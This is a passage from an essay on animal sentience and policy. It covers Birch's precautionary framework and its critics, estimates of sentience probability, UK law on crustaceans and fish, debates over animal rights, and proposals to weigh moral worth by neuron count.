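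2. Adequacy: does it reduce the risk of suffering to an acceptable level, or at least as far as any permissible option could?
3. Reasonable necessity: does it avoid imposing more cost than an adequate response needs? A ban on cricket farming might fail here if the machine is enough.
4. Consistency: can the panel justify any difference from the way the law treats other animals?

He doesn't want experts to answer these questions alone, because they can build their own values into scientific advice. In March 2020, for example, British government advisers recommended closing schools to protect hospitals from COVID-19. They had implicitly judged that the benefit to vulnerable patients outweighed the harm to children, and no democratic process had examined that judgement. He argues that the decision wasn't theirs to make, though he doesn't claim they were wrong.

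### Who decides what is irresponsible to ignore?

In 2025 the journal *Animal Sentience* published Birch's summary of his book, *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, followed by more than twenty replies. In *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, West (2026) argues that Birch breaks his own democratic principle because scientists decide which animals are candidates before any panel meets. West's objection is that this decision requires moral judgements for which the scientists don't answer to the public.

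This objection is persuasive. Birch acknowledges that calling a possibility "irresponsible to ignore" requires a value judgement. Someone could agree with him on all the facts about insect larvae and still think that a 5 percent chance of sentience is too high to ignore when farmers kill billions of them. If experts leave larvae off the list of candidates, a panel may never get to make that judgement.

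Birch relies on what he calls a scientific meta-consensus, an agreement about which theories deserve serious consideration even though scientists disagree about which is true. West would replace it with formal expert elicitation, which collects expert opinions in a structured way and makes the value judgements in them visible. For larvae, an organiser might ask thirty specialists separately to estimate the probability of sentience and give their reasons, then publish all the answers. The panel could see whether the estimates clustered around 5 percent or ranged from 0 to 60, and decide on the public's behalf what probability was too high to ignore. Some choices would still be hidden, because the organiser would select the specialists, and a group of insect biologists might give very different answers from a group of workspace theorists.

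Farhan Lakhany, in another reply, argues that the framework can't be both neutral between theories and useful. Birch allows that a reasonable person might believe that every living thing is conscious, but he excludes plants because they lack evidence that such a person would consider irrelevant. If he dropped the demand for this evidence, every living thing would be a candidate and the framework would give no guidance. Birch answers that people can hold such a view as a speculation and still agree that public policy needs more support than that. Some won't agree, so the framework isn't fully neutral. But any usable policy has to exclude some theories, and excluding those with the least evidence seems fairest.

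The legal scholar John Adenitire worries instead that the search for consensus will produce very weak protection. If a policy has to be acceptable to everyone in the zone, including philosophers who deny that animals have moral status, it can be no stronger than the least demanding view allows. Sebo (2024) shares this concern in *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, an essay comparing Birch's book with his own. He thinks a one in a thousand chance of mattering morally should be enough for some consideration. Birch gives no figure, but his threshold appears to be higher.

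Birch argues that wrongly denying sentience tends to do more harm than wrongly attributing it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, reply that appealing to caution doesn't settle which mistake to avoid. Someone who most wants to avoid hurting fish will restrict fishing on suggestive evidence, but it is also cautious to wait for stronger evidence before restricting people's freedom. This is the best defence of something like the high-confidence rule, at least for laws. It is much less convincing as a defence of the cricket farmer, who could choose to spend the $2,000.

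They also doubt that the panels would work, because a group of 150 can't hold a real conversation, most members would need a long time to understand the science, and whoever writes the list of options has much of the power. Birch answers the last point by proposing that organisers publish the options in advance and let outsiders add feasible ones. Because animals can't sit on the panels, he has no equally good answer to the worry that the panels will favour human interests.

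### Where the probabilities come from

The expected-value rule requires an estimate of the probability that an animal is conscious. *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (Muehlhauser, 2017), written for the funder then called the Open Philanthropy Project, was an early attempt to estimate such probabilities for charitable giving. Muehlhauser found no existing theory of consciousness satisfying, so he surveyed many kinds of evidence and reported his own impressions. He concluded that mammals, birds and fishes are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be. He described himself as a non-expert and his probabilities as "made-up".

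The research organisation Rethink Priorities completed a large project on invertebrates in 2019, at first without publishing numerical estimates. It later estimated the probability of sentience for 18 kinds of animal, and Duffy explains the method in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*. Each animal's starting probability came from three researchers' earlier estimates. Contractors then used published studies to judge how likely the animal was to have each of a list of markers. A computer turned these judgements into 10,000 simulated animals and compared each one's score with the score of unconscious processes in humans. The animal's probability rose if it scored higher and fell if it scored lower.

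| Animal | Average probability of sentience | Range covering 90 percent of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.93 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| Chicken | 0.88 | 0.63 to 0.99 |
| Octopus | 0.78 | 0.44 to 0.99 |
| Bee | 0.47 | 0.04 to 0.91 |
| Salmon | 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.91 |
| Fruit fly | 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.92 |
| Crab | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.85 |
| Black soldier fly | 0.29 | 0.08 to 0.57 |
| Nematode | 0.07 | 0 to 0.27 |

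Comparing animals with unconscious human processing is a good idea, because a marker that people show without awareness is poor evidence of sentience in a fly. But the results depend heavily on the starting estimates. The average for bees was 0.45 before the simulation included any markers and 0.47 afterwards. Nobody had made a starting estimate for salmon, so Duffy used the one for crabs. This largely explains why the results for the two are so close, but it is an odd assumption if having a vertebrate midbrain matters for sentience.

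The simulation started black soldier flies and fruit flies with the same estimates, but the final estimates for black soldier flies were much lower. It counted any marker that nobody had studied as absent, and researchers have studied fruit flies far more. Duffy warns about this bias against understudied animals and says the formula for how far the evidence moves each estimate is somewhat arbitrary.

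Another approach is to start from the theories. Birch lists five positions he thinks policymakers should take seriously, from least to most inclusive. The table shows invented weights that two scientists might give these positions, one favouring workspace theory and the other Merker's midbrain theory. It assumes that any animal meeting a condition is sentient.

| What sentience requires | Animals that qualify | Workspace theorist | Midbrain theorist |
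|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mechanisms found only in primates | None of the four below | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Mechanisms found only in the mammalian neocortex | Mouse | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| A neocortex, or something that does the same job | Mouse, crow | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| A midbrain, in vertebrates only | Mouse, crow, trout | 15 percent | 10 percent |
| A midbrain, or something that does the same job | Mouse, crow, trout, bee | 20 percent | 60 percent |

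Adding up the rows in which each animal appears gives its probability of sentience.

| Animal | Workspace theorist | Midbrain theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 95 percent | 95 percent |
| Crow | 85 percent | 90 percent |
| Trout | 35 percent | 70 percent |
| Bee | 20 percent | 60 percent |

The two scientists agree about the mouse and nearly agree about the crow, but the midbrain theorist's estimate for the bee is three times the workspace theorist's, even though they accept the same experiments. If they apply their bee estimates to crickets, both will buy the $2,000 machine. The $50,000 machine is worth buying only if the estimate is above 30 percent, so the midbrain theorist will buy it and the workspace theorist won't. The farmer doesn't have to know which theory is right to decide on cheap measures.

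### Ten million ants and one neighbour

The expected-value rule has a consequence that many people find absurd. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about 10^19. Suppose that each has a 10 percent chance of being sentient and, if sentient, one millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain. The rule would then give insects as a group more than a hundred times the moral weight of all eight billion humans. Sebo, writing on the assumption that classical utilitarianism is true, calls a result of this kind "the rebugnant conclusion".

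One response is to ignore very small probabilities, which works well against a more extreme version of the problem involving microbes. Suppose there are 10^30 bacteria, each with a one in a billion chance of being sentient and a billionth of a human's capacity for welfare. They would outweigh humanity by more than a hundred to one. But if the chance is one in a million billion, humanity outweighs them by thousands to one. No evidence favours either figure, so the calculation gives us no reason to do anything. The post *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* reaches a similar result by extending Rethink Priorities' assumptions to microorganisms. The post adds that Bob Fischer, who led the work behind those assumptions, thinks the method doesn't apply to creatures as simple as silkworms, let alone microbes.

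Ignoring tiny probabilities wouldn't exclude insects, however. According to Rethink Priorities' *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, the probabilities that shrimps and insects are sentient are closer to 10 percent, which is not extremely low. With the figures above, insects would outweigh humans at any probability over about 0.08 percent, which is slightly below even Sebo's threshold.

A better response is that people choose between particular actions, not between all insects and all humans, so what matters is how much difference each action would make. The cricket farmer's machine affects 10 million crickets, however many other insects there are. Nobody knows how to improve the lives of most wild insects, or whether those lives are good or bad overall. The large number of insects therefore doesn't automatically make helping them the best use of money.

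This makes the problem less urgent but doesn't solve it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a runaway trolley that will destroy either a colony of ten million ants or your neighbour. With the figures above, the ants' combined expected weight equals that of one human, and with twenty million ants, under the rule you should let your neighbour die. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to give ants a much lower weight, deny that small harms to many can add up to a large harm to one, or accept that morality involves more than expected value.

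Risk aversion doesn't settle the question either. In the Rethink Priorities report, Clatterbuck distinguishes three kinds. Suppose a donor can help either 1,000 chickens, which are probably sentient, or 100,000 shrimp, which probably aren't.

| What the donor most wants to avoid | What the donor will favour |
|---|---|
| The worst outcome, in which huge numbers of shrimps suffer and nobody helps | The shrimps |
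| Spending money that makes no difference | The chickens |
| Acting on probabilities that nobody can estimate well | The chickens, or more research on shrimps |

Tomasz Żuradzki, in his reply to Birch, asks for a clearer account of which kind of aversion the precautionary framework assumes, because different kinds lead to different policies. Donors already have to choose between causes such as shrimp and chickens. Matt Ball, who campaigns on behalf of chickens, complains in *science suffering and shrimp* (2025) that shrimp advocacy raised more in a few months than the chicken charity One Step for Animals had received in over eleven years, and he blames reasoning based on expected value. He has an obvious interest in the outcome, and the sums don't show which charity does more good, but they do show that expected-value calculations can influence where money goes.

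Birch's framework avoids the problem in practice because it doesn't require anyone to add up the interests of all insects. A citizens' panel would never agree to demolish London to save the insects that die there each year. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that nothing in his principles explains why demolition would be disproportionate. The panel's members would reject it because they are human, and they may also be right, but the framework gives us no way to determine whether they are. The case for the $2,000 machine doesn't depend on whether they are right. Someone who would save the neighbour over any number of ants can still think it wrong to let 10 million crickets die slowly to avoid spending a fiftieth of a cent on each.

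## What changes in law and practice when an animal is recognised as sentient?

In 2022, the British Parliament recognised crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient, a year after Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the government. Cooks could still boil lobsters alive afterwards with little risk of prosecution. By the end of 2025, ministers had concluded that the practice was unacceptable, but they relied on a different law.

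### A committee and a reply

The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* covers all vertebrates other than humans, along with cephalopods and decapods. It imposes duties on ministers, not on cooks or fishermen. A committee appointed by the Secretary of State may report on any government policy and say whether the government has had "all due regard" to how the policy might harm animals' welfare. A minister must then lay a written response before Parliament within three months. According to the official *Commentary on provisions of Act*, days when Parliament is dissolved, prorogued or on a longer break don't count towards the three months.

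If UK ministers planned to subsidise crab pots, the Animal Sentience Committee could ask whether anyone had considered how long crabs would be stuck in them. The minister would have to answer, but could still pay for the pots. Lord Benyon, then a minister, told a parliamentary committee that ministers would use their own judgement and take wider factors into account, including economic ones. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 creates no offence of cruelty, so nobody can prosecute a cook under it for hurting a crab.

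The UK's Animal Sentience Committee chooses which policies to examine, and has reported on dangerous dogs, rented housing and online safety. In March 2026 it published its views on a law restricting glue traps. *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2026) appeared almost six months later, though parliamentary breaks may explain much of the delay. In it, the government thanked the committee for confirming that the government had properly considered animal welfare when the law was passed.

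A policy can pay due regard to an animal's welfare and still allow people to kill it. ShootingUK's *Sentience committee backs deer culling policy* (2026) reports that the sentience committee found in November that Defra, the environment department, had paid due regard to welfare in its policies on deer and grey squirrels. Nobody involved doubted that deer are sentient. The committee did want a review of shooters' competence.

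### Which laws cover a crab

The rules that might protect a crab from a particular person are in other laws, most of them older, and each defines "animal" differently. The Animal Sentience Committee's opinion *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (January 2026) compares these definitions, and the table simplifies that comparison. "General rule" means that people must not cause avoidable suffering when they kill the animal, but have no detailed instructions to follow.

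| Law | Fish | Octopuses | Crabs | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Act 2022 (government policy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 (cruelty and neglect) | Yes, if not living wild | No | No | No |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (experiments) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Killing regulations 2015 | General rule | General rule | General rule | General rule |
| Farmed animal regulations 2007 | No | No | No | No |
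| Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 (who may treat animals) | No | No | No | No |
| Zoo Licensing Act 1981 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The zoo law has the widest definition of "animal", covering any multicellular organism that isn't a plant or a fungus, which presumably includes sponges. The law exists to license collections of animals, so Parliament didn't need to decide which of them could suffer.

The most important gap is that the Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against cruelty, doesn't cover invertebrates. A prosecutor can use it to charge someone who torments a goldfish but not someone who torments an octopus. Ministers could extend the Act to invertebrates by regulation, without passing a new one. This would have little effect at sea, because the Act exempts anything that happens in the normal course of fishing.

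The committee calls these discrepancies "unjustifiable on scientific grounds" and wants Parliament to use the Sentience Act's definition throughout. Its argument is persuasive for the goldfish and the octopus, but it is less clear that all the differences are scientific mistakes. The 2006 law also leaves out animals living wild, though a wild rat can presumably suffer as much as a pet one. A pet rat has an owner who has taken charge of it, which is a good reason for the law to require someone to feed it but not a wild rat. That isn't a reason to care less about pain that people deliberately inflict on the wild rat, and the committee is particularly worried about hunting and pest control.

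### Boiling a lobster

The change of policy on boiling came from the killing regulations. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) describes the legal argument, which the Animal Law Foundation and others put to the Welsh Government in July 2026. In outline:

1. Anyone who kills an animal that the regulations cover must not cause it avoidable pain, distress or suffering.
2. Lobsters are covered, and they are sentient.
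3. Boiling a lobster can take several minutes to kill it, whereas a competent person can split one lengthwise in ten seconds or less.
4. Boiling a lobster alive therefore causes avoidable suffering and is already illegal.

The rule against causing avoidable pain is older than the Sentience Act. Before 2022, a cook could have argued that lobsters feel no pain. That is much harder to argue now that Parliament has recognised them as sentient. Recognition therefore supplied the factual premise needed to apply the existing rule to lobsters, without creating a new offence.

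Campaigners had made a similar case to Defra and threatened to go to court, according to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025). That December, in Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025), the government promised guidance on killing decapods and said it would clarify that live boiling "is not an acceptable killing method". Some outlets, including Semafor in *England will ban boiling lobsters alive* (2025), reported this as a new ban, but guidance can only explain what the existing regulations require.

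A minister told Parliament on 31 March 2026 that the guidance was "under development", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cephalopods and Shellfish* (2026), and Defra appears not to have published it by early December. In *Crustacean Welfare* (2026), the Shellfish Association of Great Britain says it expects the guidance to rule out boiling, freezing or chilling conscious animals. Cooks would have to stun them electrically, spike crabs in two places or split lobsters along the whole body. The association also expects the guidance to cover only larger crustaceans killed on land, which would leave out prawns and shrimps, although they are also decapods. Shoppers will still be able to buy live crabs, since a minister said there were no plans to ban live sales, according to Parallel Parliament's *Shellfish* (2025).

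The industry's main objection is cost. In GB News' *Boiling live lobsters set to be outlawed under Labour’s animal rights crackdown*, the association's chief executive, David Jarrad, warns that restaurants unwilling to spend about £3,500 on a stunning device will import frozen seafood instead. The association says that all the major processors already stun crustaceans and that the main supermarkets stopped selling live ones years ago, so the cost would fall mostly on fishmongers, restaurants and caterers.

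The £3,500 device costs a restaurant about 67 pence a lobster if it cooks 20 a week and keeps the device for five years. At only two a week, the cost rises to £6.73 a lobster, which might be enough to make the restaurant take lobster off the menu. But a cook with some training can split a lobster with a knife instead, so cost is a weak argument for boiling.

Jarrad's point about imports is stronger. If diners switch to lobsters killed in a country with no rules, the guidance will spare British lobsters by shifting the harm to foreign ones. Applying the same standard to imports could prevent this, though it would be harder to enforce. The association also complains that Defra fixed the main aims of the guidance before working on it with the industry. None of these objections depends on denying that lobsters feel pain.

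### What recognition has done for fish

British law has protected fish for much longer than lobsters, but that protection is still limited, so time alone might not improve how lobsters are treated. The cruelty law of 2006 covers farmed fish, and the killing regulations forbid causing them avoidable suffering. Yet Defra acknowledges that there are no detailed rules for killing fish and no requirement to stun them first. It has promised to introduce such rules, subject to consultation.

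*Thirty Years to Decide How Fish Should Die* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026) reports that government advisers recommended legislation on fish slaughter in 1996 and returned to the subject in 2014 and 2024. The blog, which campaigns for animal rights, says there was still no draft law in October 2026. Up to 77 million fish are killed a year, and the blog says three government bodies told the charity Animal Equality that they carried out no routine inspections of fish slaughter. This is some evidence that doubt about sentience was never the main obstacle, because ministers who accepted that fish can suffer still didn't write the rules.

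The Animal Welfare Committee (2026), a separate body that advises on farming, is reviewing how farmed fish live before slaughter. Its November work plan still lists a review of decapods for later. That review matters because a minister said in March that the government was still building the evidence and had made no decision on adding decapods to the cruelty law (Parallel Parliament, *Shellfish*, 2026).

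### Crabs in the laboratory

A British researcher needs a licence to inject acid into a trout or an octopus, and has to show that the likely benefits justify the harm. Neither rule applies to someone repeating Barr and Elwood's experiment on shore crabs. The Animal Sentience Committee points out that there are also no requirements for training, ethical review or less painful methods, and no official code for housing or killing the crabs.

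The Home Office, which regulates animal experiments, has chosen to move in stages. In *Regulation of decapods*, a letter to the government's scientific advisers dated 6 March, Reynolds (2026) explains that researchers will first adopt industry-led welfare standards, with voluntary reporting and some training. Officials will then fill gaps in the guidance and perhaps commission technical advice. Ministers will wait until after these steps to consider whether to bring decapods under the 1986 law, and the letter gives no date.

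Some delay is defensible, because inspectors who know how to assess pain in a mouse may not know how to assess it in a prawn, and a licence would do little good if nobody knew which anaesthetic worked. But squid and cuttlefish already have legal protection despite the same uncertainty. Voluntary standards are also likely to attract the laboratories that were already the most careful.

### A standing process for new evidence

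Insects are further from legal recognition. The Sentience Act allows ministers to add other invertebrates to its list, but nobody is responsible for deciding when the evidence is good enough. The Animal Sentience Committee isn't an obvious candidate, since its published remit covers animal welfare, not the definition of sentience. In its January opinion, the committee recommended that the government establish a clear process.

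On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals repeated that request in an open letter to Defra ministers. Veit (2026), who signed the letter, reproduces it in *Breaking News*. The signatories want the government to protect animals consistently once it has recognised them as sentient, and to set up a transparent procedure for deciding when new evidence should trigger a formal review. They single out farmed insects and cite the New York Declaration, which now has nearly 600 signatures. There was no sign of a government reply by 5 December, only nine days later.

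The second request is modest, and granting it earlier would have been useful. Parliament added decapods and cephalopods after the government commissioned a single review, which a different minister might never have done. The letter does not say how strong the evidence should be before a review starts, or before ministers add an animal. Setting those thresholds is partly a moral decision, as West argued about Birch's list of candidates, so a good procedure would need to specify who sets them.

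### Rules outside Britain

The Shellfish Association of Great Britain lists only four countries with formal national rules on crustacean welfare: New Zealand, Switzerland, Austria and Norway. Parts of Italy, Australia and Canada have local rules. The association reports that neither the United States nor the European Union treats crustaceans as animals in general welfare law.

Since 2013, an EU directive has required authorisation for experiments on live cephalopods such as octopuses, as it does for mice, but it doesn't cover crabs. Britain's research law also covers cephalopods but not crabs, because Parliament amended it to implement the directive. An EU treaty recognises animals as sentient and requires governments to pay full regard to their welfare when making certain policies, while respecting religious rites and cultural traditions. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 partly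 replaced that duty after Brexit.

Two American states have gone further on octopuses. Washington banned octopus farming in 2024, and later that year California banned both farming octopuses and selling farmed ones. The reviewers who advised the British government in 2021 had already concluded that high-welfare octopus farming was impossible. The bans were easier to pass than a rule about lobsters would be, because neither state had an octopus-farming industry to close. The company Nueva Pescanova has sought permission for a farm in the Canary Islands that would produce about a million octopuses a year, and an American state can only stop the company from selling them within that state.

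### How many animals

Britain rears and slaughters about 1.1 billion meat chickens a year, according to Defra, about 14 times the highest figure for its farmed fish. Worldwide, farmed fish almost certainly outnumber farmed chickens. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually from 1990 to 2019* (Mood et al., 2023) puts the number killed in 2019 at between 78 and 171 billion. For Rethink Priorities, Waldhorn and Autric (2023) estimated that farms kill 300 to 620 billion shrimps a year, and Rowe (2020) estimated that farms raise 1 to 1.2 trillion insects a year.

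The ranges are wide because governments record these animals by weight, so researchers have to estimate their number by dividing the total weight by the weight of a typical animal. A tonne of four-kilogram salmon is 250 fish, while a tonne of 20-gram shrimps is 50,000 animals. If the typical shrimp weighed 15 grams instead, the same tonne would contain nearly 67,000.

Most farmed shrimps are penaeids, the group for which the 2021 reviewers had the least evidence. The Sentience Act covers them, but the coming guidance on killing probably won't. British rules on killing also don't apply to farms in Ecuador or India. Recognition has so far had its clearest effect on crabs and lobsters in British kitchens, which are a tiny share of the decapods that people kill.

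### From welfare to rights

All of British ministers' promises on lobsters concern how people treat and kill them. Recognising sentience does not by itself commit us to more than that, for the reasons shown in the table, although some campaigners who want more think it does.

| Demand | What has to be true, besides the lobster's sentience |
|---|---|
| Kill it quickly | Causing pain that people could easily avoid is wrong |
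| Don't kill it for food | Even a painless death harms the lobster, and a good meal can't justify that harm |
| Don't own it | Ownership is a wrong in itself, or owners will never take its interests seriously |
| Don't confine it | The lobster has an interest in directing its own life, beyond avoiding pain and boredom |

Bentham accepted the first demand and rejected the second, because he thought animals were no worse off for being dead. One could object that death deprives a lobster of good experiences, but this requires evidence that lobsters have them, and most of the evidence about lobsters concerns pain. Regan's theory could support all four demands for an animal that is the subject of a life, but nobody has shown that a lobster remembers and anticipates in the way he had in mind.

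The legal scholar Gary Francione tries to derive the third demand more directly from sentience. In *Introduction to Animal Rights* (2000), he argues that as long as animals are property, courts will weigh an owner's interests against those of a thing the owner is entitled to use, and the owner will nearly always win. He concludes that we have to stop owning animals if we are to take their suffering seriously. Britain's treatment of lobsters partly supports him, since ministers are willing to question how lobsters are cooked but not whether they are eaten. It also counts slightly against him, because people may have to stop boiling lobsters even though they still own them.

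Cochrane, who bases rights on sentience, accepts the second demand but not the third or fourth. In *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012), he argued that sentient animals have rights not to be killed or made to suffer, but that most have no right to liberty, because they don't form and revise their own plans as people do. He considers it acceptable to keep an animal if its life goes well.

### Elephants in court

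The best-known recent attempts to win a legal right for animals in the United States relied on autonomy rather than sentience. The Nonhuman Rights Project petitioned the New York courts on behalf of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo who had once passed the mirror test of self-recognition. It sought a writ of habeas corpus, which courts use to order the release of someone who is unlawfully detained. The group argued that elephants are autonomous beings who choose how to act, and that Happy was therefore entitled to move to a sanctuary. It didn't claim that the zoo had broken any welfare law.

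New York's highest court rejected the petition in June 2022 by five votes to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care, but held that the writ protects only human beings. They also worried that a ruling for Happy would call pet ownership, farming and medical research into question. In dissent, Judge Rowan Wilson pointed out that courts had used the writ to free enslaved people, whom the law then treated as property. He thought courts could extend it to an elephant without giving her all the rights of a person.

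Colorado's Supreme Court reached the same result in January 2025, in a case about five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. The state's law gives the right to petition to a "person", and the judges held unanimously that an elephant isn't one, however sophisticated its mind. Neither court denied that elephants are sentient, and a declaration of their sentience by Parliament or a state legislature would not have changed either ruling.

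Arguing from autonomy has a tactical advantage, because a court could free an elephant without having to free every chicken. The New York majority feared the wider consequences anyway. The disadvantage is that a win for the group would not have brought animals such as lobsters any closer to having rights, because evidence that they can suffer doesn't show that they are autonomous.

### Reform or abolition

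Animal advocates disagree about how to regard the promised guidance. In *Boiling Lobsters Was Never The Problem*, HERBIVORE CLUB (2025) takes the abolitionist view that "this ban is right, and it is nowhere near enough." It objects that people will still kill lobsters by other methods, and that more humane methods mainly make the public comfortable with the result. It argues that if we accept that lobsters are sentient, we can't say their treatment doesn't matter. That is true, but a cook who splits a lobster in ten seconds to spare it pain isn't denying that its treatment matters. The objection to killing it at all needs one of the further premises, which HERBIVORE CLUB assumes without defending.

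Reformers want to extend existing protections. Crustacean Compassion's *Join the #PodSquad* argues that "recognition isn't protection" and asks ministers to add decapods and cephalopods to the cruelty law. But that law forbids only unnecessary suffering, and people generally judge suffering necessary if there was no kinder way to achieve the same end, whether or not the end was worth the suffering. In *animal welfare strategy for England 2025* (2026), its reply to the government's strategy, the Animal Sentience Committee questioned whether the concept of unnecessary suffering was still fit for purpose. This criticism is the strongest part of the abolitionists' case, and someone can accept it without accepting that nobody may own an animal.

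In practice the two camps often ask for the same things. PETA's slogan is that animals are not ours to experiment on, eat or wear. But PETA UK's *Tell the Government to Close the Loophole* objects that the 1986 law that licenses animal experiments leaves out decapods. If ministers extended the law to decapods, a researcher could still inject acid into a crab, but would need a licence, some training and a benefit large enough to justify the harm.

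## Does a bigger or richer mind count for more?

Parliament could extend the cruelty law to crabs without deciding how much a crab's pain counts compared with a dog's. A donor choosing between a charity for chickens and one for people does have to make that kind of comparison. It depends on three separate questions:

- Is the animal sentient?
- If so, how intensely can it feel?
- Does a feeling count for as much in the animal as an equally intense feeling would in a human?

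Three people could all value a chicken at a tenth of a human and still disagree about every answer.

| Person | Probability that chickens are sentient | Intensity compared with a human | Weight given to an equal feeling | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 percent | One half | Full | 0.1 |
| Ben | 100 percent | One tenth | Full | 0.1 |
| Carla | 100 percent | One half | One fifth | 0.1 |

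Better experiments on chickens might change Anna's or Ben's mind, but they wouldn't change Carla's view that human feelings deserve extra weight, because that is a moral view.

Singer's rule that similar interests deserve similar weight implies that Carla is wrong. Rethink Priorities calls the rule "unitarianism" and considers the alternative very hard to defend, although *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings* points out that unitarianism differs a lot from everyday morality. Carla has to explain why the same pain matters more in a human. If her answer is intelligence, a toddler's pain should matter less than an adult's, which few people believe. She could say instead that we owe more to other humans, as parents owe more to their own children, but that is a reason to help humans first and doesn't make a chicken's pain any less bad.

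### Counting neurons

Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* reports that the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested weighing animals' interests by how many neurons they have. A beetle with 50,000 neurons would count for less than a millionth as much as a human. The idea is that more neurons can process more information, which might make experience richer or more intense. Researchers can also count neurons, whereas nobody can directly measure pain in another species.

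A chicken's brain has about 220 million neurons and a human's about 86 billion, so if moral weight were proportional to neuron count, about 390 chickens would equal one human. Someone who thinks the cortex matters most might count only cortical neurons. Scott Alexander's blog post *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019) uses figures of 50 million for the chicken's wild ancestor and 16 billion for a human, which would make about 320 chickens equal to one human. The choice of count matters more for elephants, which have three times as many neurons as humans overall but only about a third as many in the cortex.

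Alexander also asked 50 of his readers how many of each animal would have the same moral value as one human. One of his commenters then asked 263 people similar questions, and they earned three cents each. The table gives the median answers.

| Animal | Number needed to match a human's cortical neurons | Alexander's readers | Paid respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 2 |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 1 |
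| Pig | 38 | 35 | 5 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 25 |
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 60 |

The match for pigs and cows is striking, but it appeared only among Alexander's readers, whom Rethink Priorities' *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count* describes as a convenience sample. The paid respondents may have answered carelessly, but their answers are a reason not to assume the first survey shows what people in general believe. Alexander has since said he is no longer confident in the post.

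Even a perfect match would be weak evidence. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver points out that people would probably also rank chimpanzees above pigs, pigs above chickens, and chickens above shrimp for cuteness.

Weighting welfare by neuron count doesn't always favour humans. Shriver imagines a choice between raising the welfare of ten people by two points each and doing the same for 5,000 chickens. If one person counts as much as 390 chickens, the chickens' gain is worth 25.6 human points and the people's gain is worth 20. Shriver calculates 12.8 for the chickens, which favours the people, but counts only one point per chicken instead of two.

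### What the count leaves out

Shriver's main objection is that each step in the argument from neuron counts to moral weight is weak. For example, how much information a brain can process depends on the number of neurons, but also on how many connections they have, how far apart they are and how fast they fire. Small brains have some advantages because their signals travel shorter distances. Bees can recognise by sight an object they have only touched, which scientists once thought required a large brain.

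The inference from intelligence to intensity of experience is even weaker. A clever animal may dread an injury before it happens, but *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, Shriver's summary of the Rethink Priorities report, suggests that intelligence can also dull suffering. A human patient can tell herself that the pain will soon be over, which a chicken presumably can't do.

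Evidence from humans doesn't show that more neurons produce stronger feelings. In one study, people with a thicker cortex in certain areas were more sensitive to painful heat. But chronic pain is more often associated with a loss of volume in areas linked to pain. In 2013 Tor Wager and his colleagues trained a computer program to recognise physical pain from brain scans with over 90 percent accuracy. The program relied on a pattern of activity rising in some places and falling in others, not on the total amount of activity.

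These studies compare people with roughly similar numbers of neurons, so they can't rule out that a 300-fold difference between species affects how intensely animals feel. But they remove one reason to think it does. Shriver adds that most leading theories of consciousness include no claims about the number of neurons.

An animal presumably needs some minimum number of neurons to feel pain. But if what matters is a particular ability, such as learning across a gap in time, researchers can test for it directly. Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be one part of a combined measure.

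### Phi as a moral weight

Unlike neuron counts, integrated information theory takes account of how neurons affect one another. If moral weight were proportional to capital Phi, the theory's measure of how much consciousness a system has, two brains with the same number of neurons could differ enormously in moral weight. Among the six-unit networks that Albantakis and colleagues compared, the lattice would count for about 880 times as much as the ring.

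If moral weight increased with Phi, a large enough grid of inactive logic gates would count for more than any human. A donor who wanted to do the most good might then have to build grids instead of helping chickens or people. Few people would accept this, and integrated information theory doesn't require them to, because Phi doesn't measure whether an experience feels good or bad. The grid could have a very high Phi without feeling anything pleasant or unpleasant.

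A more modest proposal would use Phi only to compare animals that we already believe can suffer. But this needs a reason to think that animals with more integrated brains suffer more intensely, and the theory doesn't supply one. The problem isn't unique to this theory. *The Scientific Study of Consciousness Cannot and Should Not Be Morally Neutral* (Mazor, Brown and colleagues, 2022) observes that the leading theories have fairly little to say about how suffering relates to other aspects of consciousness. The comparison also can't be made yet, because nobody has computed Phi for any animal.

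### From a list of traits to a fraction

Rethink Priorities tried to estimate intensity more directly, in a project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer. Its researchers estimated welfare ranges, the distance between the best and worst an animal can feel. They assumed hedonism, the view that only good and bad feelings make a life go well or badly. They also assumed unitarianism, which allowed them to treat differences in welfare range as differences in moral weight.

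Since nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling in another species, the researchers asked what pleasure and pain might be for. An animal might use feelings to judge how good or bad something is, to compare options on a common scale, or to learn. The researchers then searched published studies of 11 farmed species for more than 90 traits that might indicate these abilities, including parental care and adjusting when a rule is reversed.

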